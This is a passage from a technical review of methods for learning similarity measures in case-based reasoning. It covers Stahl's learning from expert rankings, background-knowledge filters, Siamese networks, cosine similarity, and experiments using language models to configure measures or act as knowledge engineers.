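With ordinal feedback, the numbers $u_i$ record only the order. If the expert puts $c_1$ first and sees no difference between $c_2$ and $c_3$, the values could be 2, 1 and 1. The training data consists of these examples for $m$ queries.

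The retrieval error measures how far the system's ranking departs from the expert's. The program goes through every pair of ranked cases, with $c_i$ at least as useful as $c_j$ according to the expert, and assigns a penalty $e(c_i, c_j)$:

- $\alpha$ if the expert prefers $c_i$ but the two similarity scores are practically equal (they differ by no more than a small threshold $\varepsilon$)
- $\beta$ if the expert sees no difference but the scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$
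- $\gamma$ if the expert prefers $c_i$ but $c_j$ scores higher by more than $\varepsilon$
- 0 otherwise

Typically $\gamma$ is the largest penalty, since a reversed pair is the worst mistake. Stahl then adds up the penalties:

$$E_I = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} e(c_i, c_j) \cdot \frac{i + \theta}{i}$$

The parameter $\theta$ increases the penalty for mistakes near the top of the list. If $\theta$ is 0, every pair counts equally. If $\theta$ is 10, the program multiplies the penalty by 11 when the better case of the pair is the expert's first choice, but only by 3 when it is the fifth. The error of the measure is the average of $E_I$ over all the queries.

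A developer can also use this error to check a hand-built measure, without any learning. An expert ranks cases for a few queries, and the developer counts how often the measure ranks them differently. Unlike the leave-one-out test, this check does not depend on the quality of the stored solutions or the adaptation rules.

### Adjusting the weights

Gradient descent is a standard method for reducing an error in small steps. It works out how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the error. $E_I$ is unsuitable for this, because it jumps when two cases change places and stays constant in between. Stahl therefore multiplies each penalty by the difference between the two similarity scores:

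$$E_S = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{q} \sum_{k<l} \big|Sim(q,c_k) - Sim(q,c_l)\big| \cdot e(c_k,c_l) \cdot \frac{k+\theta}{k}$$

For a weighted sum, the slope of this error with respect to the weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial E_S}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{q} \sum_{k<l} \big(sim_i(q,c_k) - sim_i(q,c_l)\big) \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(Sim(q,c_k) - Sim(q,c_l)\big) \cdot e(c_k,c_l) \cdot \frac{k+\theta}{k}$$

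where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The program updates each weight and rescales the results so that they sum to 1 again:

$$w_i' = w_i - \lambda \cdot \frac{\partial E_S}{\partial w_i}, \qquad w_i^{new} = \frac{w_i'}{\sum_j w_j'}$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. If the new weights reduce the error, the program keeps them. Otherwise it goes back to the old ones and tries a smaller step.

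The three invented patients from earlier can illustrate one update. With weights of 0.5 for glucose, 0.3 for BMI and 0.2 for age, patient A scored 0.835 and patient B 0.781. Suppose a physician says that B is the more useful case. The pair is then in the wrong order. Let $\gamma = 1$, $\theta = 0$ and $m = 1$. B's local similarities are 0.60, 0.95 and 0.98, and A's are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90. Since B should come first but has the lower score, the sign is −1, and the slopes are

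$$-(0.60 - 0.95) = 0.35, \qquad -(0.95 - 0.60) = -0.35, \qquad -(0.98 - 0.90) = -0.08$$

Stahl suggests choosing $\lambda$ by deciding how much the weights may change in the first step. If the limit is 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.05/0.35, or about 0.143. Before rescaling, the weight for glucose falls to 0.45, the weight for BMI rises to 0.35 and the weight for age rises to 0.211. The table shows the rescaled weights and the scores after this step and a second one with the same $\lambda$.

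| | Glucose | BMI | Age | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.835 | 0.781 |
| After step 1 | 0.445 | 0.346 | 0.209 | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| After step 2 | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.218 | 0.802 | 0.820 |

After the second step, B ranks first, the error is 0 and the weights stop changing. The weight of age has also risen because B happened to be a little closer to the new patient in age, although the physician may not have considered age at all. Only further rankings could correct this.

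The algorithm may also stop at weights that are better than any others nearby but not the best overall. Stahl therefore recommends starting from an expert's estimate of the weights, or running the algorithm from several random starting points and keeping the best result.

A stranger problem with $E_S$ is that it can be 0 for a measure that does not rank the patients at all. Suppose all the patients in the training data have the same employment status. A measure that puts all its weight on that attribute would give them all the same score for any query, making every difference in the formula, and therefore the error, 0.

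### Learning whole tables and curves

Gradient descent adjusts only the weights. Stahl uses an evolutionary algorithm to learn the local similarity functions as well. It keeps a population of candidate measures, creates new ones by combining and randomly changing existing ones, and removes those with the largest error. The algorithm doesn't need a slope, so it can use $E_I$ directly.

The algorithm needs a way to write each local function as a list of numbers. For a numeric attribute, it stores the similarity at a fixed set of differences between query and case, and draws straight lines between these points. With seven points, a price function could be

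$$(1,\; 1,\; 1,\; 1,\; 0.2,\; 0.05,\; 0)$$

The fourth number is the similarity when the price is what the customer asked for. The numbers to its left are for cheaper products and those to its right are for more expensive ones, so this customer accepts any lower price but hardly any increase.

Another candidate might be (0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4), which treats cheaper and more expensive products alike. The algorithm can cut both lists after the fourth number and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. This gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4), which suits a customer who likes low prices and tolerates higher ones. It can also average the two lists, or pick each number at random from one of them. Mutation then replaces single numbers with random ones, or shifts a group of neighbouring numbers up or down together. Some of these changes become smaller in later generations,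 so the search is broad at first and more local later.

For a symbolic attribute, the candidate is a similarity table. Cutting a table at an arbitrary place would often separate related entries, such as those in the row for "mini-tower", which all describe how well other casings satisfy a customer who asked for a mini-tower. The algorithm can therefore also take whole rows or columns from each parent.

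In this representation, the numeric functions depend only on the difference between two values, so the algorithm could not learn the earlier rule about glucose readings on opposite sides of 140, however many rankings it was given. The developer would first have to add a virtual attribute for whether glucose is above 140.

Errors in the weights and local functions can also offset each other. If the weight of an attribute is far too high, the algorithm may learn a local function that gives every pair of values nearly the same similarity. The rankings may then look reasonable, but an expert who read the weight would think the attribute mattered a great deal. Stahl tried learning the weights first, the local functions first, and both together in two ways. With enough training data, the results were about equally good.

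### Two experiments with simulated experts

Stahl tested the method in two experiments that used rankings supplied by software instead of human experts. He explains that suitable people are hard to find for pure research, and lists tests with human rankings as future work.

The first experiment was about recommending personal computers. The case base held 15 computers with 11 attributes each, and 15 adaptation rules could modify them, for example by adding memory. Stahl wrote an initial similarity measure that judged how well a finished computer met a customer's request but ignored the adaptation rules. To create a training example, the program generated a random request, adapted all 15 computers to it and ranked the adapted versions with the initial measure. The learning algorithm then had to predict this ranking from the original computers. A good measure should penalise a small hard disk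 only slightly if a rule can replace the disk, but should more heavily penalise a motherboard that rules out the requested processor.

Training used up to 200 requests, and testing used a separate 200. Before learning, the most useful computer ranked first for 30% of the test requests and in the top three for 55%. The table shows the averages after learning with the evolutionary algorithm. The ranges cover the four ways of combining weights and local functions.

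| Training requests | Weights only: first | Weights only: top three | Weights and local functions: first | Weights and local functions: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 67% | 34–43% | 68–75% |
| 100 | 44% | 71% | 39–47% | 73–77% |
| 200 | 44% | 72% | 45–47% | 77–80% |

The weights alone account for most of the improvement. Gradient descent gave similar results for the top three when it learned only weights, and ran five to six times faster. It was also more reliable with little data. Five training requests were enough for an improvement in every repetition, while the evolutionary algorithm needed at least 35 in the worst case. Stahl did not expect either method to reach 100%, because whether a part is replaceable can depend on other attributes. For example, a customer who wants a laptop can't have just any hard disk.

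Fifty requests would take an expert more work than the number suggests, because each one came with a ranking of all 15 computers, which contains up to 105 pairwise comparisons. A person who ranked three cases per request would supply only three comparisons each time.

The second experiment was closer to this situation. Its case base held 100 used cars from a website, described by eight attributes. The initial measure was knowledge-poor, with equal weights. Stahl wrote a second measure to represent the preferences of an imaginary group of customers. For each request, the system retrieved ten cars, and the simulated customer picked the best three and ranked them.

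Stahl also added errors to the feedback, affecting about 10% of the training examples in one version and about 30% in another. Some of the affected examples had one randomly chosen car, and others had three. He tested the learned measures on 250 requests without errors and repeated the experiment three times. Before learning, the customer's favourite among all 100 cars was in the top three for 32% of the test requests. After learning, the figures were as follows:

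| Examples with errors | Weights only, 100 examples | Weights only, 1,000 examples | Weights and local functions, 100 examples | Weights and local functions, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 42% | 37% | 62% |
| About 10% | 40% | 44% | 27% | 56% |
| About 30% | 38% | 43% | 18% | 54% |

Errors made almost no difference when the algorithm learned only weights, but they did serious harm when it also learned local functions from 100 examples. With errors in 30% of the examples, the learned measure was much worse than the equal weights it started from. This is typical of overfitting, in which an algorithm fits the peculiarities of its training data and does badly on new queries. With 1,000 examples, learning the local functions was worthwhile at every error level.

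A team with only a hundred short rankings from a physician should therefore probably learn the weights and leave the local functions as the expert defined them. Even this may be optimistic for human experts. The simulated customer used a weighted sum of local similarities, which is the kind of measure the algorithm was trying to learn, and a physician who compares patients in some other way could be harder to imitate. Even for the simulated customer, after the algorithm had learned from 1,000 error-free examples, the favourite car came first for only 34% of the requests. Stahl suggests that the algorithm needed still more examples, and that a limited number of points could only approximate the customer's local functions.

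The errors were also random, so they tended to cancel out over many examples. More rankings would not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for patients from the same hospital.

Three years later, Stahl and Gabel's *Optimizing Similarity Assessment in Case-Based Reasoning* still described results from artificial tasks and public datasets, and named real applications as the next step. Schröder and colleagues' web application collects suitable feedback from heart specialists, but in 2026 they had not yet trained a model on it.

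### Different measures can fit the same rankings

Even a perfectly consistent expert may not supply enough information to determine the measure. In the example with three patients, the physician said only that B is more useful than A. The algorithm produced weights of 0.390, 0.392 and 0.218, but weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 also put B first, as does a measure that uses only age, so all three have a retrieval error of 0.

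The two sets of weights rank some other patients differently, however. Suppose patient C has a glucose value of 140, a BMI of 38 and an age of 47, which gives local similarities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.96. The learned weights rank C above B, by 0.835 to 0.820, while the second set ranks B above C, by 0.851 to 0.812. If the physician never compares B with C, the training data cannot show which set is better.

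Asking about B and C would settle this, so the developer could look for pairs that the remaining candidates rank differently. Stahl calls choosing the queries and cases for feedback an open problem. In his experiments, the program generated the queries at random, and in the used-car experiment the simulated customer saw only the ten cars that the initial measure ranked highest. A very useful car ranked fortieth would have been left out of that request's training example.

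The measures Stahl's algorithms produce are still ordinary weights, tables and curves. Stahl and Gabel count this as an advantage, because people can easily understand such measures and developers might use them to explain results. But if several sets of weights fit the expert's rankings equally well, we can't tell from the set the algorithm happens to find why the expert preferred B.

### Adding what the expert can state

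Knowledge that the expert can put into words helps to narrow the choice. Stahl himself advises entering by hand whatever an expert can state and an engineer can encode with reasonable effort, and learning only the rest. For example, the training data may not contain a rare exception that an expert would mention in an interview.

Gabel and Stahl, in *Exploiting Background Knowledge when Learning Similarity Measures*, developed this idea for the evolutionary algorithm. They attach a filter to each local function, and another to the weights, which keeps new candidates from contradicting what people already know about the measure. Some of this knowledge requires very little work from the expert:

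- A value should normally be fully similar to itself.
- If direction doesn't matter, the table should be symmetric, which halves the number of entries left to learn.
- For numeric attributes, a larger difference in the same direction should not produce a higher similarity.

The case base can also show which entries in a similarity table need precise values. Gabel and Stahl imagine 160 computers, 50 with a "Combo" disc drive and 15 with a CD-R drive. If the program uses each computer once as a query and compares it with all the others, it looks up the similarity of two Combo drives 2,450 times and of two CD-R drives only 210 times. The algorithm can then choose from many possible values for the common comparisons and only a few for the rare ones, where it has little data and could easily overfit.

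Experts can add more specific information. They can give a range for a table entry, such as 0.6 to 0.8, or a single value with a level of confidence. They can also put the attributes in order of importance without choosing numbers.

Combining a ranking with an order of importance can greatly narrow the range of possible weights. Suppose the physician says that B is more useful than A, and also that glucose matters more than BMI. If the weight of age stays at 0.2, the first statement requires a glucose weight below about 0.42, and the second requires one above 0.40. Either statement alone allows a wide range of weights, but together they allow almost none. The weights that gradient descent found would violate the second statement, because they give BMI slightly more weight than glucose.

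Gabel and Stahl tested the filters on public datasets where the task was to name a class or predict a number. The feedback came from the known answers in the data, so these tests did not use expert rankings either. With 25 training examples, learning with both kinds of knowledge reduced the error by an average of 27% across six datasets, compared with learning without filters. With 200 examples, the reduction was only 8%, because the extra examples supplied much of what the filters had contributed.

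The 2006 article by Stahl and Gabel also compares the results with a simple default measure. With 25 examples and no background knowledge, learning reduced the error only to 96% of the default measure's. Adding both kinds of background knowledge reduced it to 71%. Without background knowledge, the algorithm needed 200 examples to reach about 58%.

### Treating a preference as uncertain evidence

Stahl's method looks for a single measure with the smallest error. In *Learning Solution Similarity in Preference-based CBR*, Abdel-Aziz, Strickert and Hüllermeier instead keep track of how probable many measures are. In preference-based case-based reasoning, a case records that one solution was better than another for a problem, rather than that a solution worked, as in a conventional case. Nobody therefore has to know the best solution or put a number on its quality.

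The method assumes that each problem has an ideal solution $y^*$, even if it doesn't exist in practice. A customer might have an ideal red wine that nobody produces. The closer a solution is to this ideal, the more likely it is that the customer will prefer it. The probability of preferring $y$ to $z$ is

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{e^{-\beta \Delta(y, y^*)}}{e^{-\beta \Delta(y, y^*)} + e^{-\beta \Delta(z, y^*)}}$$

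where $\Delta$ is a weighted sum of local distances. The parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to Stahl's penalty) describes how reliable the feedback is. Suppose $y$ is at a distance of 0.2 from the ideal and $z$ at 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0, the answers are pure chance and the probability is 0.5. It rises to about 0.73 for $\beta = 5$ and 0.98 for $\beta = 20$. An occasional surprising answer therefore doesn't contradict the model, and two solutions of nearly equal quality should produce mixed answers.

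To learn the weights, the program starts with a list of possible weight vectors, usually all equally probable, and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each observed preference. For example, if the list has two equally probable vectors, and the observed preference had a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second, their new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The program learns $\beta$ together with the weights in the same way.

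This has a clear advantage when several measures fit the same rankings, because they all keep a substantial probability and the developer can see that the rankings haven't settled which one is right. The system loses some of this information when it solves the next problem, because it then uses the average of the weight vectors. Abdel-Aziz and colleagues also point out that the ideal solution is rarely available, so the program substitutes the best one it has found, which adds errors to the training data. They illustrate the method with simulations, including one on recommending red wines.

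They also differ from Stahl in learning the similarity between solutions rather than between problems. A developer could apply the same probability model to rankings of past patients by replacing the distance to an ideal solution with the distance between each past patient and the new one.

### When experts contradict themselves or each other

Stahl expects experts to be inconsistent, and notes that they may rank the same cases differently the next day. Several experts can supply more rankings, but they will also produce more contradictions. He suggests that a program could look for obvious contradictions and ask the expert again, but his algorithms do not do this.

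If the contradictions are careless mistakes, more rankings should help, as they did in the used-car experiment. But experts can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose one physician ranks B above A and another ranks A above B. The error that gradient descent minimises is then smallest when A and B get the same score, which matches neither physician's ranking. Stahl's algorithms also reduce the average error over all the queries, so the ranking for a particular query may get worse even when learning succeeds overall.

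One solution is to learn a separate measure for each group of users who want different things from the system. Stahl proposes this for shops, because a parent looking for an economical family car and a driver looking for a sports car may need different rankings even if they enter the same query. Two groups of physicians who treat the same condition with different aims might also need separate measures. But each group would have to supply its own rankings, and the developer would first have to find out whether the physicians disagree about the aims of treatment or only about these two patients.

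## Can outcome data or a language model supply the missing knowledge?

Collecting separate rankings from every group of physicians would take a lot of their time. Many projects have case bases that record what happened to each past patient, so a program can instead look for the attributes associated with recovery. Developers can also ask a large language model which attributes matter or how similar two cases are. Both approaches save experts work, but it is less clear that either supplies what the experts know.

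### Setting functions and weights from the data

The simplest approach keeps the weighted sum and sets its parameters from data. Verma and colleagues do this for local functions, making the curve steeper or flatter depending on how widely an attribute's values are spread. *Learning similarity measures from data* (Mathisen, Aamodt and colleagues, 2020) tested a closely related method from Abdel-Aziz and colleagues' work on preferences. It used 14 public datasets in which every case belongs to a class, such as a species of iris. For each test case, the program retrieved the most similar training case and counted an error if the two belonged to different classes.

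With equal weights and the same standard local function for every attribute, 28% of retrievals were errors on average. Fitting the local functions to the data raised this to 30%. Two datasets strongly affected this comparison. The fitted functions cut the error rate from 32% to 7% on tic-tac-toe positions. They raised it from 42% to 81% on data about a beam with a weight on each side, where the task is to say whether the beam tips left, tips right or balances. Always answering "left" would be wrong only 54% of the time, so the method clearly doesn't suit that dataset. Without the beam data, the fitted functions do slightly better on average, with 26% errors against 27% for the standard function.

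Weight multiplied by distance determines how the beam tips, regardless of the spread of either attribute. More generally, the spread of an attribute's values doesn't show how much the attribute matters, and the developer needs outcome data to find that out.

A common way to get weights from outcomes is to score each attribute by how well it predicts the outcome on its own, then rescale the scores to sum to 1. One such score is information gain, which measures in bits how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose 50 of 100 past patients recovered, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about each patient's outcome. Of the 50 who slept well, 40 recovered, and of the 50 who slept badly, 10 did. Knowing how a patient slept reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28. If mental distress and physical activity also divide the patients into groups of 50, and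 the recovered patients split 35 to 15 on distress and 30 to 20 on activity, the gains are 0.12 and 0.03. The weights are then about 0.65 for sleep, 0.28 for distress and 0.07 for activity.

A physician can read and dispute these weights just like hand-made ones, and the calculation supplies the exact numbers that experts have trouble giving. But it scores attributes one at a time, so if the questionnaire asks about sleep twice, both questions get a high weight and sleep counts double. For the same reason, an attribute can score zero and still matter. If younger patients recover on a demanding exercise programme and older patients on a gentle one, neither age nor programme may predict recovery by itself.

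Witschel and Martin (2019), in *Learning and Engineering Similarity Functions for Business Recommenders*, argue that people and algorithms are good at different parts of this work. Learning algorithms can adjust weights, but they can't easily detect a missing attribute. For systems that advise businesses, Witschel and Martin therefore propose showing users the past projects behind a recommendation and letting them remove any that aren't really similar. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the remaining projects score higher than the removed ones.

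After that, a knowledge engineer looks for removals that the attributes cannot explain. Suppose the system retrieves projects A, B and C, which have the same client, the same number of requested features and almost the same stated purpose. The user reads the full descriptions and removes only B. No set of weights could separate B from the other two, so the vocabulary must lack whatever led the user to remove it, and the engineer can look for what is missing.

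This position paper doesn't compare the accuracy of learned and engineered measures. In an earlier experiment on estimating the effort of new projects, Witschel and Martin found that users felt confident about removing projects and trusted the recommendations more when they could do so. Their point about missing attributes also applies to outcome data, because an algorithm can't weight the attribute that made B different if nobody recorded it, however many outcomes the algorithm has.

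### Letting a neural network compare the cases

A neural network can replace the weighted sum altogether. Mathisen and colleagues describe similarity measures in general with one formula:

$$S(x,y) = C\big(G(x),\, G(y)\big)$$

The function $G$ turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which should keep the information useful for comparison. The function $C$ compares the two embeddings and returns the similarity. Developers can write each function by hand or learn it from data, which gives four combinations.

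| | Comparison written by hand | Comparison learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedding written by hand** | A weighted sum built with experts | Stahl's learned weights and local functions |
| **Embedding learned** | Siamese networks | Extended Siamese networks |

(In Stahl's work $G$ does nothing, and the program compares the attribute values directly.)

A Siamese network passes two cases through identical copies of a network and compares the outputs with a fixed formula. Researchers introduced it in 1994 to compare signatures. Another group later trained one on selfBACK data, after labelling each pair of cases "genuine" if both belonged to the same class and "impostor" otherwise.

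Mathisen and colleagues added two designs of their own. The first trains an ordinary classifier, which predicts the class of a single case, and then uses its output as the embedding:

$$S(x,y) = 1 - \lVert G(x) - G(y) \rVert_2$$

For example, a classifier might give one patient a 70% chance of full recovery, 20% of partial recovery and 10% of none, and another patient 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance between the two lists is 0.14, so the similarity is 0.86. Training is quick because the network doesn't have to process pairs of patients.

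However, this measure rates two patients as similar whenever the network predicts the same outcome for both, even if one has back pain and the other an injured shoulder. It comes close to Richter's extreme example of a measure that already contains the diagnosis, and the retrieved case mainly illustrates the classifier's prediction.

The second design, the extended Siamese network, also learns the comparison. It takes the difference between the two embeddings, number by number and ignoring signs, so that the order of the cases doesn't matter. A further small network turns these differences into a similarity. During training, the correct similarity $s$ is 1 if the two cases belong to the same class and 0 if they don't, and the program minimises

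$$L = \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\big(L_c(x) + L_c(y)\big) + \alpha\,\big|s - S(x,y)\big|$$

where $L_c$ is the error in classifying a single case. After trying 100 values of $\alpha$ on the beam data, Mathisen and colleagues chose 0.15, so most of the weight in the formula falls on classifying each case correctly. The table shows the average error rates on the 14 datasets after 200 and 2,000 training passes through the data.

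| Measure | 200 passes | 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Siamese network | 18% | 18% |
| Siamese network | 20% | 20% |
| Network that takes both cases as one input | 27% | 20% |
| Distance between classifier outputs | 27% | 19% |
| Equal weights | 28% | 28% |
| Equal weights, fitted local functions | 30% | 30% |

The gains varied a lot between datasets. After 2,000 passes, the extended Siamese network had an error rate of 2% on the beam data, against 43% for equal weights. The improvement was smaller on the medical datasets, where the error rate fell from 29% to 21% for breast masses seen in mammograms, from 24% to 21% for heart disease and from 30% to 27% for diabetes. On a dataset about types of glass, equal weights did slightly better than any of the neural networks.

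These experiments used networks that are tiny by today's standards, mostly with two hidden layers of 13 units in each part. More importantly, the experiments included no measure built by an expert. Equal weights put about as little domain knowledge into a weighted sum as possible. The results are therefore good evidence that learning from outcomes is better than having no domain knowledge, but the learned measures might still do worse than a physician's weights.

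Working with pairs can also make a dataset look larger than it is. The 105 patients in SupportPrim PT form 5,460 pairs, but these contain the outcomes of only 105 people. Developers may also not understand the measure a network has learned. Mathisen and colleagues leave investigating this to future work, and suggest changing one attribute of a query at a time to find where the most similar case switches to another class.

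### What cosine similarity does and does not guarantee

Developers often compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It takes little computation and does not depend on the lengths of the embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, ranking by cosine gives the same order as ranking by straight-line distance, because the squared distance is then $2 - 2\cos(x,y)$.

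Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance that is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. For the embeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first and last are each 0.29 from the middle one but 1 from each other, which is more than the two shorter distances combined. Retrieval methods that rely on the triangle inequality have to use the angle itself or the straight-line distance.

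The cosine is also symmetric. It can't represent the judgement that a cheaper car is fine but a more expensive one is not, unless the developer uses one network to embed queries and another to embed cases.

A high cosine similarity shows only that the network's embeddings of two cases point in nearly the same direction. Whether one case is useful for solving the other depends on how the developers trained the network. Suppose a network predicts recovery by adding 3 times the first number of an embedding to 2 times the second. Two patients with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the first number becomes ten times as large for every patient and its multiplier falls from 3 to 0.3, the predictions stay the same, but the cosine similarity of the two patients rises to 0.995.

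So if developers take embeddings from a network trained for another task, the cosine may partly be an accident of training. A network trained on the cosine itself, like the one for signatures, avoids this problem, but its quality depends on which pairs people labelled as alike. With either network, a cosine of 1 doesn't mean that two patients are the same, because they may differ on something the network ignores. A score of 0.8 from one network also can't be compared with 0.8 from another.

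### Faster comparison of workflows

Embeddings can also save computing time. Comparing two workflows normally requires a slow search through possible mappings between their parts. *Ranking-Based Case Retrieval with Graph Neural Networks in Process-Oriented Case-Based Reasoning* (Hoffmann and Bergmann) uses graph neural networks to speed this up. For a sandwich recipe, the network turns each ingredient and cooking step into a list of numbers. It updates each list several times, using information from the connected ingredients and steps, and then combines the lists into one embedding for the whole recipe.

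One version embeds each recipe separately and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity, so the system can compute the embeddings of all stored recipes in advance. Another version passes information between the two recipes while processing them and also learns how to make the final comparison. It can pick up more complicated relationships but takes longer.

Hoffmann and Bergmann also changed what the networks predict. A small error in a similarity score can reverse a ranking. If the true similarities of two recipes are 0.81 and 0.80, predictions of 0.79 and 0.82 are both quite accurate but put the wrong recipe first. They therefore trained networks to predict which of two cases is more relevant to the query:

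$$p = \sigma\big(MLP([v_q - v_1,\; v_q - v_2])\big)$$

Here $v_q$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the embeddings of the query and the two cases, $MLP$ is a small neural network, and $\sigma$ converts its output into a number between 0 and 1. A value of at least 0.5 means that the first case is more relevant. To rank the cases, the program can add up each case's scores against all the others. If A scores 0.6 against B and 0.9 against C, B scores 0.7 against C, and each reverse comparison scores 1 minus the original, the totals are 1.5 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.4 for C. Tests with recipes, data-mining workflows and manufacturing processes suggested that this can improve retrieval considerably with little loss of speed.

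Hoffmann (2025) extends this work in a doctoral thesis, *Hybrid AI for Process Management*. One aim is to approximate the slow graph comparison more efficiently. Because most organisations have too few recorded processes for training, Hoffmann also creates artificial variations of the ones they have. Weich, Schultheis and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of Time Series Embedding for Efficient Retrieval in Case-Based Reasoning*, use embeddings because complex similarity measures for time series are also slow.

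A network that imitates an existing measure still depends on an expert to supply that measure's ingredient categories and weights, and any mistakes in them will probably carry over. Hoffmann and Bergmann point out that their preference network could instead train directly on people's comparisons of cases, which would make it another way of learning from experts' rankings.

### Three ways to use a language model

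Methods that use outcome data or neural networks need a reasonably large case base. A language model can estimate how similar two patients are even if the clinic has no records. *LLsiM* (Lenz, Hoffmann and Bergmann, 2025) tests three ways of using a language model.

The first is to give the model descriptions of the query and a stored case and ask for a numerical similarity score. The second is to ask the model which of two stored cases is more similar to the query. The third is to have the model configure an ordinary similarity measure by choosing its local functions and weights. The case-based reasoning system, rather than the model, then uses that measure to compare the cases.

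The third way has practical advantages. To rank 105 patients, the developer would need 105 scores or up to 5,460 preferences for every query, but would need a configuration only once. The same query then always produces the same ranking, and a physician can read and change the weights.

Lenz and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those of manually built measures in three domains. The model's direct scores did not agree well with the manual rankings, but the measures the model configured gave very similar rankings. The comparison dates from 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so a current model's direct scores might agree better.

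### What agreement with the baseline proves

The result is only as informative as the manual measures. The documentation of the accompanying code, *LLsiM*, which the Trier research group publishes under the name wi2trier, describes those for used cars and recipes. The car measure has 11 attributes, all with a weight of 1. Seven, including fuel, transmission and colour, use the Levenshtein distance, the edit distance between two words.

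This measure therefore compares fuels by their spelling. Turning "gas" into "diesel" takes five changes, and turning it into "hybrid" takes six. Dividing by the length of the longer word and subtracting the result from 1 gives gas and diesel a similarity of 0.17, and gas and hybrid a similarity of 0, even though most hybrids run on gas. By the same calculation, a grey car is more similar to a green one (0.6) than to a silver one (0.17).

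Mileage has the same flaw as the year of manufacture in the CBRkit demonstration. Its linear function runs from 0 to 9,999,999 miles, so a difference of 100,000 miles lowers the local similarity by only 0.01. Since all the weights are equal, a mismatch between gas and hybrid lowers the overall similarity about as much as a difference of ten million miles, and few car dealers would say they compare cars this way.

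The baseline rankings for cars seem to reflect little expertise, although Lenz and colleagues call them "expert-defined". A language model could come close to this baseline by choosing equal weights and standard functions, without any knowledge of cars. If a model's direct scores reflected the facts that hybrids burn gas and that 200,000 miles is a lot, they would differ from the baseline for good reasons. Poor agreement could therefore mean that the model's scores are better than the baseline. The only way to find out is to compare both rankings with those of people who know about used cars.

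The recipe measure contains more knowledge. It compares ingredients and cooking steps using category trees whose values somebody chose, and it gives an ingredient's name a weight of 2 and its amount a weight of 1.1. If a model configured a measure that agreed with this one, that would be better evidence that the model can supply knowledge about cooking. But the recipe measure still compares the names of whole recipes by spelling.

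### Language models as knowledge engineers

Besides configuring similarity measures, a knowledge engineer also writes the vocabulary and creates cases. In *Large Language Models as Knowledge Engineers* (2024), Brand, Malburg and Bergmann tested language models on these last two tasks for a model factory at the University of Trier, with machines such as an oven, a milling machine and a warehouse.

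For the vocabulary, they gave each model the formal description of one of the factory's services, such as moving a workpiece to a certain position, and asked it to rewrite the description in the format of their case-based reasoning software. They varied the instructions, the number of worked examples and the form of the description, and ran every combination five times. A program then checked whether the result matched the version experts had written.

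The models often succeeded, and all of them did better when the description was in ordinary language. Explicit instructions helped most models, but asking them to think step by step made the results worse. Performance dropped sharply when the worked examples did not resemble the task. Many errors were small, such as a wrong variable or a missing tag, and a person could fix them quickly.

For the cases, each model saw one or more production processes and had to invent a new one that the factory could carry out. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, produced no valid cases. It either asked for more information or made up equipment, including a "cooling station". Some smaller, openly available models produced valid cases. All these models are now old, so their relative performance is weak evidence about current ones.

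In the vocabulary test, experts had already supplied the knowledge in the description of each service, and the language model only translated it into the software's format. This is useful because projects have to pay someone to do that translation, but it doesn't help with knowledge that an expert has never stated. Brand and colleagues left similarity measures and adaptation knowledge to future work.

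In March 2025, 16 researchers proposed a broader programme in the research manifesto *Case-Based Reasoning Meets Large Language Models* (Bach, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the two methods have complementary weaknesses. Case-based systems need knowledge that is hard to acquire, while language models have trouble with accuracy, explanation and limited memory. A language model could help to fill the knowledge containers, and a case base could give the model actual past experience to work from. The manifesto identifies research directions but does not show that the combination works.

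In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?* (2026), McConomy, Bond and colleagues reported one of the first controlled tests of the idea. They asked three language models to find the risks in ten fictional uses of AI in real estate. The models could choose from 87 known risk patterns, each with a list of conditions that make the risk likely. An expert had already picked the five most relevant patterns for each case, and the researchers counted how many of these appeared in a model's top ten. Choosing ten patterns at random would find about 11% of them.

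In one setup, the models received the patterns and ranked them. In another, they first checked each condition of the likely patterns, marked it as present, partly present or absent, and quoted the evidence from the case. They then traced how the harm would come about and listed what would make it more or less likely. The second setup resembles the local-global principle because the model compares the parts before it judges the whole, but it uses no fixed weights or similarity function.

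With the model Grok, this procedure raised the share of the expert's patterns in the top ten from 53% to 83%. Asking Grok only to think step by step gave 57%. GPT-4o did not benefit, finding 45% with the procedure and 50% without it. A third model, DeepSeek R1, wrote such long chains of reasoning that it ran out of space before answering. A procedure that works with one language model may therefore not work with another, and a developer would have to test it again after each change of model.

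The expert was also the study's lead author, although he fixed his choices before seeing any output. He later reviewed 100 of the patterns Grok had found with the procedure, accepting 59 fully and 22 partly. Some of the patterns he accepted were not in his own top five. For example, he accepted one about feedback loops in six of the ten cases. But with only one expert and five choices per case, we can't tell whether he had overlooked these patterns or just thought them less important.

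### Whose knowledge do these methods capture?

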